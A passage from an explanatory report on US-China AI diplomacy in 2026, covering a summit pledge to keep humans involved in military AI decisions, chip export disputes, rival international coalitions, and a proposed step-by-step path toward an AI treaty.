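They met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved when AI contributes to military decisions, and that AI shouldn't launch major operations on its own. The two governments had made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's report, mentions a wider agreement on AI safety, but Bessent's account, as reported by AsiaOne, covers only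 military uses.

At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi's call was not an offer to slow down, and China has rejected proposals to do so. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

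Disputes over chips make a deal harder. The American rule on renting advanced chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry had already expressed strong dissatisfaction and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Export controls make an American pause less risky by keeping China behind, but they also give China a reason to distrust American proposals. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations.

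Both governments are also recruiting other countries. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. That December the United States launched Pax Silica, a group to secure the chip supply chain, whose early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. Neither group aims to slow AI. Malaysia and other hosts trade heavily with both powers, and joining one side's group may harm their relations with the other. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (the great powers and the giant cloud companies). If both powers supported a slowdown, these countries could join it without choosing a side.

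Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that begins with joint declarations and a promise not to be the first to launch AI cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. Secure communication channels, yearly disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs would follow, and binding limits would come only after that. The incident channel and the military promise fit the beginning of this path, but there is no sign yet of advance notice or disclosure. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
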